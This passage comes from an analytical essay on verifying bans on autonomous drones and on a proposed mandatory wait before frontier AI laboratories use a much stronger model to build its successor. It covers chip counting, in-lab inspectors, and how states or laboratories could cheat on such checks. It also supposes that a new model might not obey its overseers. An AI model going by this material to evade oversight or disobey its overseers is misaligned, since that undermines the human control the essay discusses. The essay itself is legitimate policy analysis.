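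The problem is worse with drones, because a permitted weapon and a banned one can be the same machine running different software. An owner could install new software hours after an inspector approved the drone. The appeals court's worry that Anthropic could change a model after delivery applies equally to an army that promises a treaty partner that its drones need a pilot.

Wreckage offers some evidence of whether a weapon was autonomous, as captured Russian drones without radios did in Ukraine. States could also agree to keep tamper-resistant logs showing who authorized each attack, and to hand them over when an attack is disputed. Logs would help most after accidents, when a government wants to prove it acted in good faith. A government that intended to cheat would keep a second set of weapons that did not log attacks.

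Some bans have held up reasonably well without inspections, including the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons. But no army had come to depend on those lasers when states banned them, and they were never very important to winning a war. Anti-personnel mines are a closer comparison for the infantry drones that the ICRC wants to ban. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland began leaving the mine ban treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined. If autonomous drones turn out to matter as much on the battlefield, frightened governments will probably abandon a ban on them too.

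### Slowing the research instead

No rule on weapons would prevent the sudden jump in AI that Lacey and Aschenbrenner expect. To prevent it, governments would have to slow the process in which AI helps build its successor. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

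In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law for the leading American laboratories. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had backed his call for a slowdown. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture," meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. Amodei does have a commercial interest in rules that rivals must also follow, but the wait would mainly affect companies with the strongest models, including his own.

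A fixed wait slows progress more when research is faster. If a new generation of models takes six months to build, a 90-day wait stretches that to nine, and progress from one generation to the next slows by a third. If AI has cut the time to a month, the wait makes it four months, and progress slows by three quarters. However capable the models became, there could be only about four generations a year, which rules out Lacey's scenario of a new model every few minutes. Staff could use the time to test whether the new model obeys, and the armed forces could learn how it behaves.

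The law would need a careful definition of "much stronger." Ten successive improvements of 7 percent almost double a model's ability, and if no single step counted as large, a company might never have to wait, so regulators would have to measure the total gain since the last wait. The plan would also not restrict the military use of models that had already passed their tests.

A research limit is easier to check than a weapons limit in one respect, because training the strongest models takes huge numbers of advanced chips. Only a few companies make these chips, and the data centers that house them use as much electricity as a city. Satellites could find the data centers and inspectors could count the chips. But the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions, train a model or run thousands of automated researchers, and nobody can tell which from outside. Counting chips would also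 become less useful as efficiency improved. If efficiency doubled four times, work that once needed 100,000 chips would need 6,250, which are much easier to hide.

Inspectors would therefore have to work inside the laboratories. METR's review of Anthropic suggests that outsiders can learn a good deal there, although even METR, an American nonprofit, could not publish most of the best evidence. A Chinese laboratory would have far more reason to refuse an American inspector, as would an American laboratory to refuse a Chinese one. Perhaps inspectors could report only whether a company had kept to the wait, without revealing how its research worked.

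They would also have less time to catch a cheat. In the favorable case for self-improvement, the first four doublings take about 15 months, so a laboratory that broke the rule unnoticed for that long could make its chips 16 times more productive. In the weapons example, discovering a violation after four years was soon enough.

The United States could start alone, but it would lose some of its lead over China, which Pimpale puts at seven months. If each 90-day wait set American companies back a full three months, two waits would leave a lead of one month and a third would put them behind. The actual setback should be smaller, because people could go on doing research with the older model during the wait. Still, an American government would probably accept repeated waits only if China adopted them too.

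Beijing might have reasons to agree. Both governments have said they want AI to remain under human control, and a wait would give each time to find out whether its own newest model obeys, which is useful even if the other side cheats a little. But China is behind, and it could see an equal wait for both countries as a way to preserve the American lead. The talks Trump and Xi set up in September are meant to cover testing before release, so as a first step, each side could announce when a much stronger model is ready and when the wait ends.

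An agreement of this kind would need far fewer signatories than a weapons treaty, because dozens of countries can build a drone that chooses its own targets, while nearly all the companies at or near the frontier of AI are American or Chinese. But the American and Chinese governments would be asking each other to open the laboratories that both expect their future power to depend on.
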